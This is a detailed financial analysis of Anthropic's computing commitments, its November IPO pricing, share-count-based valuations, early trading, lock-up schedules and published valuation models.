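Its suppliers have promised some of that money. Google agreed in March to provide up to $20 billion on request until December 2030. Amazon agreed in April to provide up to $15 billion, in steps of $5 billion, as the two companies reach milestones in computing capacity. Google's total falls by up to $10 billion if it uses an option to buy shares alongside the IPO, and Google was one of the buyers in the private sale. Broadcom's notes can also cover rent, so some of the scheduled payments may not need cash when they fall due. Anthropic still owes Amazon $6.2 billion on older interest-free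 loans, which it may have to repay in cash.

### Capacity for waiting customers, or fixed costs

Anthropic argues that it needs the capacity because demand exceeds supply. In the draft prospectus it predicted that demand for advanced AI would be "limited principally by the availability of compute". Rolfes said in September that Anthropic can't sell the product if the capacity isn't there. Mowshowitz thinks the company will need even more capacity than it has committed to.

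The third quarter is good evidence for this view, because Anthropic paid a premium for $5.0 billion of extra computing capacity, which a company with idle machines wouldn't do. A long-term contract therefore lowers Anthropic's costs by replacing capacity it already rents at a higher price.

The evidence of excess demand is about the summer of 2026, but most of the payments fall due after 2027. The evidence is also partly about research. If research really used nearly three-quarters of the compute in the first half, then much of the capacity is for developing models that Anthropic hopes customers will pay for later, rather than for serving customers who are waiting now. Anthropic could shift some of that capacity to customers if it ran short, but new research capacity doesn't have a buyer lined up in the way "excess demand" suggests.

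Kahn argues for treating the commitments as fixed costs, because Anthropic is bound to its suppliers for years while many of its customers are free to leave. Its signed orders at the end of June totaled $10.8 billion, or 15% of what it must pay in the year from October. Anthropic wrote in the prospectus that to meet the commitments, "We must grow our customer base and expand revenue rapidly."

Price cuts hurt Anthropic in the same way as falling demand, because it can run its machines at full capacity and still earn less from each one while paying the same rent. Kahn notes that Anthropic lists lower token prices among its risks, and lower prices had already reduced revenue growth in the third quarter.

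At the DealBook Summit in December 2025, Amodei said that too little computing capacity would send customers to competitors, and too much could leave Anthropic without the revenue to pay for it. He said the company therefore plans around a low-growth scenario near the 10th percentile, an outcome it expects to beat about nine times in ten.

If Anthropic still plans this way, the commitments are much safer than their size suggests. But he said this before the company signed most of these contracts. Its purchase commitments, excluding leases, rose from $55 billion at the end of 2025 to about $314 billion by the end of the third quarter, according to Deutscher. Outsiders also can't see the 10th-percentile forecast, which may still include a lot of growth because the company's sales had just grown twelvefold in a year when it was made.

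Suppliers earn most of this money only as they deliver working capacity, and Sean reports that Microsoft is already receiving some rented chips later than planned. A late data centre postpones Anthropic's payments, which would help in a weak year, but in a strong year Anthropic would have to return to the short-term market for computing power.

The evidence favours Anthropic's reading for the next 12 months. The company was short of capacity in the summer, sales picked up in October, and it has more than three times the cash needed for the year's payments. Nobody has comparable evidence for 2028 and later, so the commitments for those years are a bet on future growth.

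### A year in which revenue falls short

Suppose Anthropic plans for $195 billion of revenue in 2028, the middle of its projected range. It owes $117 billion for compute, the yearly average from the schedule above, and its other costs are assumed to be $40 billion, somewhat less than twice their current level. Its planned operating profit is therefore $38 billion. Now suppose revenue comes in 30% below plan.

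| | Plan | Revenue 30% lower, compute fixed | Revenue 30% lower, compute falls in proportion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $195 billion | $136.5 billion | $136.5 billion |
| Compute | $117 billion | $117 billion | $81.9 billion |
| Other costs | $40 billion | $40 billion | $40 billion |
| Operating result | +$38 billion | –$20.5 billion | +$14.6 billion |

If revenue reached $136.5 billion, about four times what Anthropic took in over the 12 months to September 2026, the company would still have an operating loss of $20.5 billion, because it had rented enough computing power for a larger increase. With these costs, it would break even at revenue of $157 billion, about 19% below the plan.

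Anthropic could reduce the loss by leaving the SpaceXAI contracts. If it gave notice on 1 January, it would save about nine months of fees, or $28 billion, and turn the loss into a profit of about $7 billion. This assumes that the $117 billion includes those fees in full and that Anthropic recognises the shortfall at once. If Anthropic expected demand to recover in a few months, it might keep the capacity, which would be slow and expensive to replace.

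Revenue above the plan would help less than the table suggests. If revenue rose 30% above the plan with no extra costs, profit would be $96.5 billion. But Anthropic would probably run out of capacity first, as it did in summer 2026, and have to serve the extra customers with more expensive compute. With fixed contracts, it would therefore bear most of the loss in a bad year but keep only part of the gain in a very good one.

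With its current cash, Anthropic could survive one year like the one in the example, and probably several. Raising more would be harder, since its share price would presumably have fallen. Google's funding also depends partly on Anthropic meeting revenue targets for the previous 12 months, and Google can defer the money if Anthropic misses them. Zinner reports that Anthropic says it has exceeded those targets in the past, but it is most likely to miss them in a year when it needs the money.

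## What the shares sold for and how the company's value is counted

Investors who bought Anthropic shares in the IPO paid $83 each. Over the first eleven days of trading, the price ranged from $73.85 to $124.17. Published values for the whole company at the IPO price run from about $1.1 trillion to $1.5 trillion because the people who calculated them counted different numbers of shares.

### The offering and the private placement

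Anthropic set its price range on 10 November, when it filed an amendment offering 825 million Class A shares at $70 to $78, for maximum proceeds of $64.4 billion. A Reuters headline that day put the proceeds at up to $69.3 billion, which matches an earlier, withdrawn version of the terms. The day before, a representative had emailed bankers that version, with about 866.7 million shares at $70 to $80, then written again to tell them the pricing figures were incorrect, according to a Reuters report cited in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Sets a $70 to $78 Price Range* (2026).

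Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), dated 17 November, still showed the same range on its cover. Dina (2026) reported in *Anthropic IPO prices at $83 a share, above range, at about $1.5tn* that investors had by then ordered close to seven times the shares on offer. Investors often ask for more shares than they want in a popular offering because they expect to get only part of their order. On 18 November Anthropic raised the price to $83 a share and the size of the sale to 980 million shares. The underwriters had an option to buy 147 million more, and they had used all of it by the time the sale closed on 20 November.

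Dina, Oreskovic and Telecompaper's *Anthropic prices 980 million IPO shares at USD 83* gave lower totals based on the terms available at the time. The totals differ only in which shares they include.

| Total | Shares counted, at $83 each |
|---|---|
| $68 billion | The 825 million first offered |
| $79.4 billion | Anthropic's own 956 million in the enlarged offering |
| $81.3 billion | All 980 million, including the co-founders' 23.6 million |
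| $91.6 billion | Anthropic's own shares plus the underwriters' extra 147 million |
| $93.5 billion | All 1.127 billion shares in the completed IPO |
| $94 billion | The 825 million first offered, plus the private placement |
| $118 billion | Anthropic's own shares, the extra 147 million and the private placement |
| $119.5 billion | The completed IPO plus the private placement |

The $93.5 billion total beat SpaceX's record of $86.2 billion, and both figures include extra shares. About $2.0 billion of Anthropic's total went to its seven co-founders for the shares they sold. The underwriters' discount was 56 cents a share, or roughly $630 million in all, less than 0.7% of the price.

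In the private placement, a sale to chosen buyers outside the public offering, seven companies bought 313 million Class N shares for $26.0 billion. According to capefearadvisors, Google and Nvidia each invested $10 billion, AMD $2.5 billion, Broadcom, Micron and Microsoft $1 billion each, and the chip manufacturer TSMC $500 million. All seven supply Anthropic or make components it depends on. They committed to dollar amounts at whatever price the public paid, so their purchases are not independent evidence that the shares were worth $83.

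Google and AMD made their purchases under earlier agreements. Google used its IPO option in full, which halves the funding it had promised in March. AMD met half of its July commitment of up to $5 billion.

### From 13 billion shares to 18 billion

In the 10 November amendment, Anthropic expected to have 13.09 billion shares outstanding, meaning issued and held by someone, after the offering. That count leaves out 1.77 billion shares that option holders can buy at prices already set, and 1.07 billion promised to staff as restricted stock units, which turn into shares when employees meet conditions such as staying long enough. Adding both gives 15.93 billion shares, worth $1.32 trillion at $83 each. That is still about $180 billion short of the $1.5 trillion in most headlines, including that of Scripps News' *Anthropic prices its IPO at $83 per share* (2026).

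The final prospectus raised the number of outstanding shares from 13.09 billion to 13.22 billion, or 13.37 billion with the underwriters' extra shares. Bot Mutiny could not confirm whether the earlier count included the private placement, but it almost certainly did. The count rose by 133 million, less than the 155 million shares added by Anthropic's enlarged offering alone. If the first count had left out the placement, the rise would have been well over 400 million.

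The final prospectus also lists every additional share that Anthropic's plans and contracts could create. capefearadvisors added these up and got a fully diluted share count of 18.14 billion. At $83 a share, that is $1.51 trillion, close to the $1.49 trillion the Financial Times reported on a fully diluted basis. The breakdown below combines the two filings, and its last component is the remainder after subtracting the others.

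| Component | Shares |
|---|---|
| Outstanding after the offering and placement | 13.22 billion |
| Amazon's remaining convertible notes | 1.55 billion |
| Options | up to 1.77 billion |
| Restricted stock units | 1.07 billion |
| Donation matching already owed, and shares held back from acquisitions | at least 0.5 billion |
| **Fully diluted count** | **18.14 billion** |

The options row is a maximum because the prospectus table counts options "net". Employees pay the company to exercise their options, and the usual method subtracts the shares the company could buy back with that money at the market price. For example, exercising options on 830,000 shares at $1.299 each would bring in about $1.1 million, enough to buy back 13,000 shares at $83, so the options would count as 817,000 new shares. The adjustment is tiny because the exercise prices are so low.

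Amazon's convertible notes are the largest item left out of the simple sum of shares, options and stock awards. Their $6.2 billion of principal converts into a fixed 1.84 billion shares, at about $3.37 each. Only 293 million of those shares were issued at the IPO, because a 12% cap on Amazon's stake limits how much it can convert at once. The remaining notes stay on Anthropic's books as debt, so a rising share price can still cause fair-value charges. They convert at the end of each quarter if there is room under the cap, and Anthropic repays any that are left at maturity in cash.

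Cash repayment would be much worse for Amazon than conversion into shares, because the remaining notes represent about $5.2 billion of principal and $128 billion of shares at the offer price. Amazon would presumably sell some of its existing shares to make room for the new ones rather than accept cash, so counting the notes as shares is realistic.

The notes also change how much of the company Amazon seems to own. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Amazon and Google will own nearly 30% of Anthropic after today’s IPO*, valued the two companies' stakes at more than $300 billion at the offer price. The final prospectus gives Amazon 14.6% of the outstanding shares and Google 13.4%, together worth $308 billion, and neither figure includes Amazon's unconverted notes. With the notes, the two stakes come to about $436 billion, of which Amazon's is $289 billion. (Amazon's 14.6% is already above 12%, so the contract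 presumably measures the cap against a wider count of shares.)

### The same price on each count

The table multiplies each share count separately by the offer price, the price of the first trade on 19 November and the latest reported closing price, $119.68.

| Shares counted | Number | At $83 | At $111.50 | At $119.68 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Class A only | 7.73 billion | $0.64 trillion | $0.86 trillion | $0.93 trillion |
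| Outstanding for accounting purposes | 12.37 billion | $1.03 trillion | $1.38 trillion | $1.48 trillion |
| Outstanding, November amendment | 13.09 billion | $1.09 trillion | $1.46 trillion | $1.57 trillion |
| Outstanding, with underwriters' extra shares | 13.37 billion | $1.11 trillion | $1.49 trillion | $1.60 trillion |
| November amendment plus options and stock awards | 15.93 billion | $1.32 trillion | $1.78 trillion | $1.91 trillion |
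| Fully diluted | 18.14 billion | $1.51 trillion | $2.02 trillion | $2.17 trillion |

The fully diluted figure in the last row may leave out the underwriters' extra 147 million shares. Including them would raise each value in that row by less than 1%.

Different share counts also explain much of the spread in valuations reported before pricing. Dealroom's figure of $1.02 trillion equals the value of the 13.09 billion outstanding shares at $78, the top of the price range. Secfi's $1.3 trillion to $1.45 trillion is close to the value of the fully diluted shares across the whole range. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Outlines Early Resale Dates as Selby Warns on AI Market* (2026) links to two other EconoTimes stories, published within a day of each other, whose headlines give valuations of $1.02 trillion and $1.5 trillion. A reader could easily have mistaken the difference for a sudden jump in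 demand.

The fully diluted count is the better measure of what the whole company costs, because future profits will be divided among all those shares. It also allows a fairer comparison with private rounds, where investors normally agree on a fully diluted value. On that basis, Anthropic's value rose 56% between the Series H in May and the IPO. Comparing the $1.11 trillion value of the outstanding shares with the Series H value of $965 billion would give a rise of only 15%. The fully diluted count is slightly too high, because some employees will leave before their awards vest.

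The outstanding count is better for working out who owns the company today. Data services also usually multiply it by the share price to get market capitalisation, so it suits a comparison with the quoted figures for Apple or Nvidia. The choice between the two counts seldom matters much for a mature company, but Anthropic's fully diluted count is 36% higher than its outstanding count.

The accounting count excludes 847 million shares that Anthropic contributed to its Public Benefit Fund. A wholly owned subsidiary holds them, so Anthropic in effect owns its own shares, and accountants leave such shares out when they calculate earnings per share.

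Some data sites show a market value far below any of these, probably because they count only Class A shares, the class that trades on Nasdaq, and leave out the 5.64 billion Class N shares, which have the same claim on profits. Counting only Class A would have given $642 billion at the offer price, less than the company's valuation in May. Anthropic's three other classes of stock have various voting rights but no economic rights, so leaving them out is correct.

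### Trading since the listing

| Date (2026) | Price | Change from $83 | Fully diluted value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 19 November, first trade | $111.50 | +34% | $2.02 trillion |
| 19 November, close | $97.17 | +17% | $1.76 trillion |
| 20 November, close | $88.30 | +6% | $1.60 trillion |
| Week of 23 November, low | $73.85 | –11% | $1.34 trillion |
| 27 November, close | about $91.85 | +11% | $1.67 trillion |
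| 30 November, close | $106.45 | +28% | $1.93 trillion |
| 3 December, close as reported | $119.68 | +44% | $2.17 trillion |
| 4 December, high | $124.17 | +50% | $2.25 trillion |
| 4 December, 9:47 a.m. in New York | $114.44 | +38% | $2.08 trillion |

The shares did not trade above their opening price for more than a week. They dropped to about $97 within half an hour of the first trade, on a day when the Nasdaq Composite fell 2.3%, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Shares Close 17% Above IPO Price After Early Retreat* (2026). AI stocks were already weak. Dina cites a 13% fall in the Nasdaq 100 from its early October peak to the day of pricing.

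The shares fell below the offer price the following week, then recovered with two large daily gains. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Stock Gains 10.98% as U.S. Indexes Rise Friday* (2026) reported the first, on 27 November, when the Nasdaq Composite rose 2.31% and chip stocks also gained. AiSeek's *Anthropic closes at $106.45, its highest price since its Nasdaq listing* (2026) reported a further 15.9% gain on 30 November, when the shares closed above $100 for the first time. The table's closing price for 27 November is calculated from the 30 November close and percentage gain. The wider market's rise explains part of the rebound, but Anthropic's shares rose several times as much.

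The $119.68 close could be from 2 December rather than 3 December. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Shares Hit Record Intraday High as Some Cybersecurity Stocks Rise* (2026) gives it for 3 December, with a high of $123.18, but the outlet published the story about three hours before trading ended that day. The next morning's prices in TMTPost's *Anthropic股价盘中创上市新高后迅速转跌，跌幅扩大至5.5%* imply that the shares finished 3 December at about $121. The two prices differ by about 1%, too little to affect any comparison here.

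On 4 December the shares set a record of $124.17, then fell to $114.44 within minutes of the opening, down 5.45% from the previous close.

### Whether Anthropic reached $2 trillion

Anthropic is worth $2 trillion at about $110 a share using the fully diluted share count, or about $150 a share using only outstanding shares.

At the offer price, Anthropic was worth less than $2 trillion on every count. Its fully diluted value was about a quarter below that figure, and its outstanding shares were worth little more than half of it. The backers had predicted the value at which Anthropic would list, so the offer price is the fairest test of their prediction. It was roughly $500 billion too high even when measured against the fully diluted value.

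At the first trade's price, Anthropic's fully diluted value was $2.02 trillion, so Slashdot could report that the company had topped $2 trillion. By the close, that value had fallen to $1.76 trillion. Cirrone and Chu's headline about a "$1.3 trillion debut" matches the value of only the outstanding shares at that day's closing price. Both headlines were accurate, but they used different share prices and share counts.

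By early December the fully diluted value had risen above $2 trillion again, and it remained above that level at the last price on 4 December. If only options and stock awards are added to the outstanding shares, whether the value ever passed $2 trillion depends on which share count is used. With the November count of 15.93 billion, the value peaked at $1.98 trillion. Including the shares Anthropic added later raises the count to about 16.2 billion and the peak to just over $2.01 trillion. The outstanding shares alone have never been worth more than $1.66 trillion.

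The fully diluted count is the most reasonable one for judging the backers' forecast, since they were private investors used to valuing companies that way. On that count, the company's value reached $2 trillion about two weeks after the listing. But investors in December had a more recent run rate than the backers had in August, so the December price doesn't show that $2 trillion was a sensible price in the summer.

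### What a first-day rise shows

Investors who got shares in the IPO had gained 17% by the end of the first day. If Anthropic had sold its own 1.1 billion shares at that day's closing price instead of $83, it would have raised $15.6 billion more. People often call this money left on the table.

That calculation assumes that investors would have bought the whole offering at $97.17. On the first day, buyers were competing for the shares that existing holders were willing to sell, and someone who missed out in the IPO may pay extra for a small number of shares. To sell more than a billion shares at once, underwriters have to find a price that even the least eager buyers will accept. They also tend to price a little low to give those buyers some protection if the shares fall. A week later the shares fell below $83, and by the same reasoning Anthropic would then have charged too much.

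The rise is evidence that demand exceeded supply at $83 that day, and it is somewhat more impressive because the market was falling. It provides little evidence about whether Anthropic will earn enough to justify either price.

The shares sold in the IPO were only 8.4% of those outstanding. Michael Kramer, a fund manager, reported in MarketWatch's *The hidden catch in Anthropic's IPO* (2026) that 857 million shares, about 6% of those outstanding, were traded on the first day. Traders probably bought and sold some of them several times. Yet each $1 move in the price changes the company's fully diluted value by $18 billion. The price rose from a low of $73.85 to a high of $124.17 in under two weeks, adding more than $900 billion to that value, though Anthropic released no new quarterly accounts in that time.

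A small supply of tradable shares can exaggerate price moves in both directions. Buyers competing for the few shares on sale have to bid the price up further to find a seller, and when they step back, a modest number of sales can push it down a long way. Anthropic's shares rose and fell sharply within their first eleven days of trading.

### Lock-ups, insider sales and the Nasdaq-100

Most existing holders have signed lock-up agreements, which stop them from selling for a set period after the IPO. But Anthropic let current and former employees, consultants, and directors and officers other than the founders sell up to about 315 million shares from the first day of trading, with a cap of 10% of the group's holdings.

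Up to 303 million more shares become available on 15 December, 303 million on 5 January, 353 million on 19 January and 353 million on 2 February. With the first-day release, that makes about 1.6 billion shares, compared with 1.127 billion sold in the IPO. Another 1.7 billion follow two trading days after Anthropic publishes its results for 2026. The agreements cover about 15.5 billion shares, including those from options, stock units and notes. MarketWatch describes further releases over the following year.

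The seven companies in the private placement have no lock-up, but their shares are unregistered, so they generally can't resell them on the open market straight away. Several also depend on Anthropic as a customer, which gives them a reason not to sell quickly.

Kramer warned on 20 November, when the shares were at $88.30, that this extra supply could lower the price. The shares fell at first, but by early December they were more than a third above $88.30. That rise isn't a fair test of his argument, because the first large release of shares after the listing is on 15 December. Moadel (2026), in *Anthropic Just Rallied 34% in a Week*, also says that lock-up expiries and insider sales could decide whether the shares stay above $100.

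The release dates are public, so investors can allow for them in advance, and an expiry won't necessarily lower the price that day. How much holders will sell is harder to predict. Many employees have most of their wealth in Anthropic shares and have good reason to sell some at almost any price, while large holders such as Google may keep nearly everything. Jack Selby, who runs the venture firm Copper Sky, has warned that later expiries could contribute to a fall across the market, EconoTimes reports.

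US executives must publicly report trades in their own company's shares. Rao's *SEC Form 4* (2026) shows that Anthropic's finance chief exercised options on 830,000 shares on 27 November and sold all of those shares. He paid $1.299 a share and sold at about $90 to $92, for roughly $75 million in total. The sale covered only about 5% of his shares, stock units and options, so it is weak evidence that he thought the price was too high. If he had waited to sell at $119.68, he would have received $24 million more.

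Anthropic joins the Nasdaq-100 on 21 December, according to TMTPost. Funds that track the index will have to buy the shares at any price. *IPO-Absturz vergessen* (2026), a German market report published in early December after the shares had reached a record, suggests that this could lift the price further. Traders know about the purchases in advance, so some have probably bought early to sell to the funds, and part of the effect may already be in the price. The funds will also be buying six days after the 15 December release, when up to 303 million more shares can be sold.

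## Does the growth in revenue justify the price?

Anyone who buys Anthropic at $2 trillion is paying mostly for profits that the company has yet to make. For that to be a good price, five things have to be true:

- Revenue keeps growing fast for years.
- Anthropic comes to keep a large share of that revenue as profit.
- It pays for the growth without giving much of the company to new shareholders.
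- Competitors and governments don't take the gains.
- Investors still pay a good price for the profits when they arrive.

Strength on one condition can make up for weakness on another. For example, a company with a high margin needs less revenue to justify the same valuation. But Anthropic can win sales by cutting prices, which lowers its margin, so the first two conditions partly conflict.

### Working backwards from $2 trillion

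The calculation below is original and uses round assumptions. It is not an analyst's forecast.

1. A buyer wants a return of 10% a year, roughly the long-run average for US shares. With no dividends, $2 trillion has to become $2 trillion × 1.1⁵, or about $3.2 trillion, in five years.
2. If investors then pay 25 times yearly earnings, Anthropic needs a profit after tax of about $129 billion.
3. If it keeps 25% of its revenue as profit, it needs about $515 billion of revenue.
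4. Third-quarter revenue multiplied by four was $67.8 billion. Revenue therefore has to grow 7.6-fold, or about 50% a year.

A profit of $129 billion would be slightly more than Nvidia's in its last fiscal year, when it earned $120.1 billion on revenue of $215.9 billion, according to Fortune (2026). At Nvidia's margin, Anthropic would need only about $232 billion of revenue to earn that much, which it could reach by growing 28% a year.

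The table repeats the calculation for other margins. Its last two columns allow for Anthropic issuing new shares, which would leave today's buyer with a smaller part of the company. The company would then have to be worth more for the buyer to earn the same 10%.

| Profit margin | Revenue needed in five years | Yearly growth | With 2% more shares a year | With 5% more shares a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
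| 15% | $859 billion | 66% | 69% | 74% |
| 25% | $515 billion | 50% | 53% | 58% |
| 35% | $368 billion | 40% | 43% | 47% |

The growth required depends much more on the margin than on the new shares. Lowering the margin from 25% to 15% adds 16 percentage points to it, while issuing 2% more shares a year adds only about three, even though the new shares would raise roughly $270 billion over the five years.

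The growth a buyer needs also depends on the purchase price. The $83 offer price valued the company at about $1.5 trillion, counting all potential shares. With a 25% margin, a buyer at that price needs revenue to grow 42% a year, to about $389 billion.

### Published valuation models

Aswath Damodaran, a finance professor at New York University, valued Anthropic at $1.48 trillion two days after the prospectus became public. 金融界's *“幼儿园小朋友”要冲万亿营收？* (2026) reports that he assumes revenue approaching $1 trillion in 2036, an operating margin of 27.5%, and a cost of capital, the yearly return that investors require, of 9.74%. He also assumes that each $1 of investment adds $3 of yearly revenue. His revenue forecast implies growth of about 31% a year for ten years from the third-quarter pace. His best case for 2036 is $1.5 trillion of revenue, and his worst is $200 billion.

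Damodaran (2026), in *The Anthropic Prospectus Arrives*, gives an operating loss of more than $8 billion for the first half of 2026, but the filing shows $693 million. He seems to have subtracted only the $72 billion revaluation charge from the net loss and left in a further expense on financing agreements. If the error carried into his model, it made the valuation too low, but probably only slightly, because nearly all the value comes from profits in the 2030s.

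In June, Harrison Rolfes of PitchBook modelled whether Anthropic was worth $965 billion. He concluded that this price required free cash flow (cash left after running costs and investment) of $120 billion to $135 billion in 2030, and revenue of $345 billion to $450 billion. That free cash flow is about equal to the yearly profit that the calculation above requires for a price of $2 trillion.

The difference comes mainly from what Rolfes expects investors to pay in 2030. A standard formula values a steadily growing stream of cash like this:

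value = next year's cash flow ÷ (required return – growth rate)

Rolfes uses a required return of 12% and long-run growth of 3%, which gives a value of 1 ÷ 0.09, or about 11 times the next year's cash flow, whereas the calculation above uses 25 times earnings. By his method, a $2 trillion price would require roughly twice the revenue he gave for $965 billion, or about $715 billion to $930 billion in 2030. His best-case valuation was $1.65 trillion.

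The research firm New Constructs was far more pessimistic. In an early October analysis summarised by Mawson, it estimated that Anthropic would need revenue of about $3.6 trillion by 2035 to justify a $2 trillion valuation. It assumed that revenue would rise by 1,000% in 2026 and double in 2027, then tested slower growth from 2028. The 2035 revenue in the table is calculated from those growth rates.

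| Model | Revenue | Margin | Value of Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| PitchBook, base case | $250–350 billion in 2030 | 30–35% (free cash flow) | $550–875 billion |
| PitchBook, bull case | $400–500 billion in 2030 | 40–45% (free cash flow) | $1.15–1.65 trillion |
| Damodaran | about $1 trillion in 2036 | 27.5% (operating) | $1.48 trillion |
| New Constructs, 36% growth from 2028 | about $1.2 trillion in 2035 | Not in Mawson's summary | $1.1 trillion |
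| New Constructs, 20% growth from 2028 | about $430 billion in 2035 | Not in Mawson's summary | $144 billion |

New Constructs puts a lower value on $1.2 trillion of revenue than Damodaran puts on $1 trillion. In its slower case, the whole company is worth only a third of its 2035 sales. That makes sense only if Anthropic's margin stays low or growth uses up most of its profit. New Constructs also worked from 2025 accounts and leaked details, before outsiders could see how much the margin had improved in 2026. Its $3.6 trillion is therefore better read as the revenue a low-margin Anthropic would need to justify the price.

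Ludovic Phalippou, a finance academic who studies private markets, rejects such models altogether. In *Anthropic at $1.4 Trillion?* (2026), he argues that the inputs matter far more than the mathematics, and that nobody can forecast them for a company whose main product barely existed a few years ago. He values the company at under $1 billion but offers no model for that figure. Competent people produced values in the table that differ by more than a factor of ten, which supports his objection. The objection has less force against a calculation that works backwards from the price, because that shows only what a buyer has to believe.

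### Whether revenue can keep growing

Growth of 50% a year would be a sharp slowdown for Anthropic, whose revenue grew by 47% in the third quarter alone. Analysts expect much more than 50% next year. Goldman Sachs forecasts revenue of about $52 billion in 2026 and $136 billion in 2027, and the investment bank Needham expects growth of 156%, according to *Wall Street calls Anthropic ‘a steal’ and ‘generational opportunity’ as stock slips* (Chittum, 2026). Goldman was a lead underwriter of the IPO, so it had an interest in a high price. Still, its 2026 forecast implies fourth-quarter revenue of only $18.8 billion, or $75 billion a year, which is below October's run rate.

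If Goldman's forecast for 2027 is right, much of the required growth will come early. Revenue would then have to rise by about 38% a year to reach $515 billion by the autumn of 2031. If Anthropic meets its own projection for 2028, the required growth after that year would be about 36% a year.

The best argument for continued growth is that most businesses have barely started using AI. Khan's Morningstar report, *Chasing New Frontiers* (2026), describes adoption as still in its early stages and expects Anthropic to add products for fields such as law, finance and healthcare. *Is Anthropic Worth $2 Trillion?* (Armstrong, 2026) gives some evidence that heavier use is possible: business users who don't use Claude Code spend less than $75 a month, while the top 5% of users spend about $1,500. If other office workers used AI as programmers do, revenue could rise many times over without any new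 customers. But code is unusually easy to test, and nobody has yet shown that lawyers or accountants will delegate as much.

Growth rates can also change faster than a valuation allows for. In June, The Irish Times' *The AI bubble question* (2026) cited the economist Noah Smith, who considered a price of 20 times sales relatively conservative for a company growing at about 130% a quarter. Anthropic's growth was 47% in the next full quarter.

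capefearadvisors calculated how much one year can matter to someone who buys at $2 trillion. It assumed that after next year Anthropic would match the fastest ten-year growth Alphabet achieved once it had reached $60 billion of revenue. If next year's revenue is $82 billion, the buyer earns 2.2% to 4.5% a year over the decade, less than the roughly 5% on a US government bond. If it is $193 billion, the buyer earns 11.4% to 13.9%.

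The lower case of $82 billion in revenue next year already looks too pessimistic. Anthropic's run rate was $81 billion in October, so its growth would have to almost stop. In this model, the final value rises in proportion to next year's revenue, so Goldman's figure of $136 billion would give a return of about 7.5% to 10% a year. That is higher than the bond's return, but perhaps not by enough to justify the risk.

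Falling prices make the required growth harder to reach. Armstrong quotes Anthropic as saying that each release cuts the cost of a task by 25% to 45%. If customers' bills per task fall that much, they have to run 1.3 to 1.8 times as many tasks to keep Anthropic's revenue from falling. So far they have run many more. After Anthropic cut the price of Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025, quarterly growth rose from 48% to 132%, by Armstrong's figures. The new model was also more capable, so the price cut doesn't explain all of the increase.

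Part of the third-quarter slowdown came from Anthropic's decision to cut off customers who broke its usage policy, which it did in August and September. Armstrong reports that these customers had provided 5% to 7% of revenue. Most were AI labs that were distilling Claude, which means training their own models on its answers. Adding back the full 7% would raise growth for the quarter from 47% to about 58%, but the true effect was smaller because these customers were still paying for part of the quarter. Most of the slowdown therefore remains unexplained, although the loss of these customers was a one-time event.

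### Whether margins will become high

Anthropic made its first operating profit in the second quarter. Avery Marquez of the IPO research firm Renaissance Capital had told Fortune in August that getting close to an operating profit would make the $2 trillion valuation "not seem so crazy". Compute costs had been falling quickly as a share of revenue, and the analysis firm Kepler, which Mawson cites, concluded that the "cost side has started to bend".

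Rolfes had set a test for this in June. Anthropic was then getting a discount on Colossus, a data centre it rents from SpaceX, and would start paying the full $1.25 billion a month in July. Rolfes wrote that if the cost of compute per dollar of revenue kept falling in the third quarter, the improvement was structural, but if it rose, the second quarter had been "a timing artifact".

Compute spending rose from 48% of revenue to 58%. Rolfes counts all compute as a cost of sales, so by his method the gross margin fell from 52% to 42%. That is still within his base case of 40% to 50%, and the high price of short-term capacity explains some of the fall. But two quarters, one favourable and one unfavourable, aren't enough to show where the margin will settle.

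The prospectus implies a much higher gross margin, around 85%, because it excludes research costs. Whether that is the better measure depends on how long a model stays useful. Armstrong reports that Claude versions released in the six months to September produced more than 80% of third-quarter revenue, and he compares Anthropic to a film studio whose success depends on its next film. A software company can cut research for a year and keep selling its old product, but if Anthropic did that, most of its revenue would be at risk within months. Its research is therefore closer to a regular production cost.

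The cost of training a model doesn't depend on how many customers use it, so if revenue grows faster than research spending, the margin rises even as research continues. Suppose Anthropic reaches $515 billion of revenue and tax takes about a fifth of its profit. For a 25% margin after tax, it would need an operating profit of about $163 billion. If costs other than compute quadruple to $91 billion, Anthropic could spend $261 billion on compute, or 51% of revenue, compared with 48% in the second quarter. A 25% margin therefore doesn't require compute to become much cheaper, as long as other costs grow much more slowly than sales.

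They did so in the third quarter, when they rose by about 13% without the donation charge. Keeping this up for five years would be harder, because a company that sells to more industries needs more sales staff and support, and cloud companies take a share of the sales they bring in. In May, Tunguz wrote in *Anthropic grew from $1B to $30B in 15 months* that Anthropic could become either a high-margin software business or a capital-intensive utility.

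### Whether Anthropic can pay for the growth

Anthropic has so far needed little outside money to cover its losses. By June it had used less than a tenth of what it had raised, and the IPO has since added to its cash. Stock pay, at about $1.1 billion a quarter, also dilutes shareholders by only roughly 0.2% a year at a $2 trillion valuation.

The objection is that the large payments have only just begun. Ken Mahoney, who runs Mahoney Asset Management, warned investors against the shares for this reason. According to Chittum, Mahoney cited a Financial Times column's estimate that Anthropic needs more than $600 billion of yearly revenue to earn an adequate return on its infrastructure commitments. The calculation above, which started from the share price, gave a similar target of $515 billion.

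Damodaran adds that computing equipment needs replacing, so the capacity these commitments buy will wear out or become outdated. He gives Anthropic's bond rating as BB+, one step below investment grade, which makes borrowing more expensive. Anthropic also sold a stake of just under 7% in the Series H round in May and about 8% in the IPO and private placement in November, both far above the 2% a year in the table.

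Those sales can slow down, because they paid for several years of spending in advance. AG Dillon, a firm that values private companies and that Mawson also cites, thinks Anthropic should spend more. It argues that Anthropic lost ground to OpenAI because it ran short of computing power, and that "over-building is now the correct error to make".

That is reasonable advice while the share price is high. If growth disappointed and the company's value fell to $500 billion, raising $100 billion would mean selling 20% of the company instead of 5%, and Anthropic would need the money more. The conditions on growth and financing would therefore probably fail together.

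### Whether competitors will take the gains

Khan gives Anthropic a "narrow" economic moat, Morningstar's term for an advantage that should keep returns above the cost of capital for about ten years. He bases this on Anthropic's research skill and cost advantage and, to a lesser extent, on the difficulty of switching suppliers. He responds to the worry that AI models will become interchangeable by arguing that businesses have paid more for the best software for over two decades, and that each new ability creates work only the leading models can do.

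Rolfes puts more weight on Claude Code. He estimated in June that it had 54% of the business market for AI coding. He argues that customers have built it into how they test and release software, so a rival with a slightly better benchmark score would not easily replace it. He expects a benchmark lead to lose half its value within six to twelve months.

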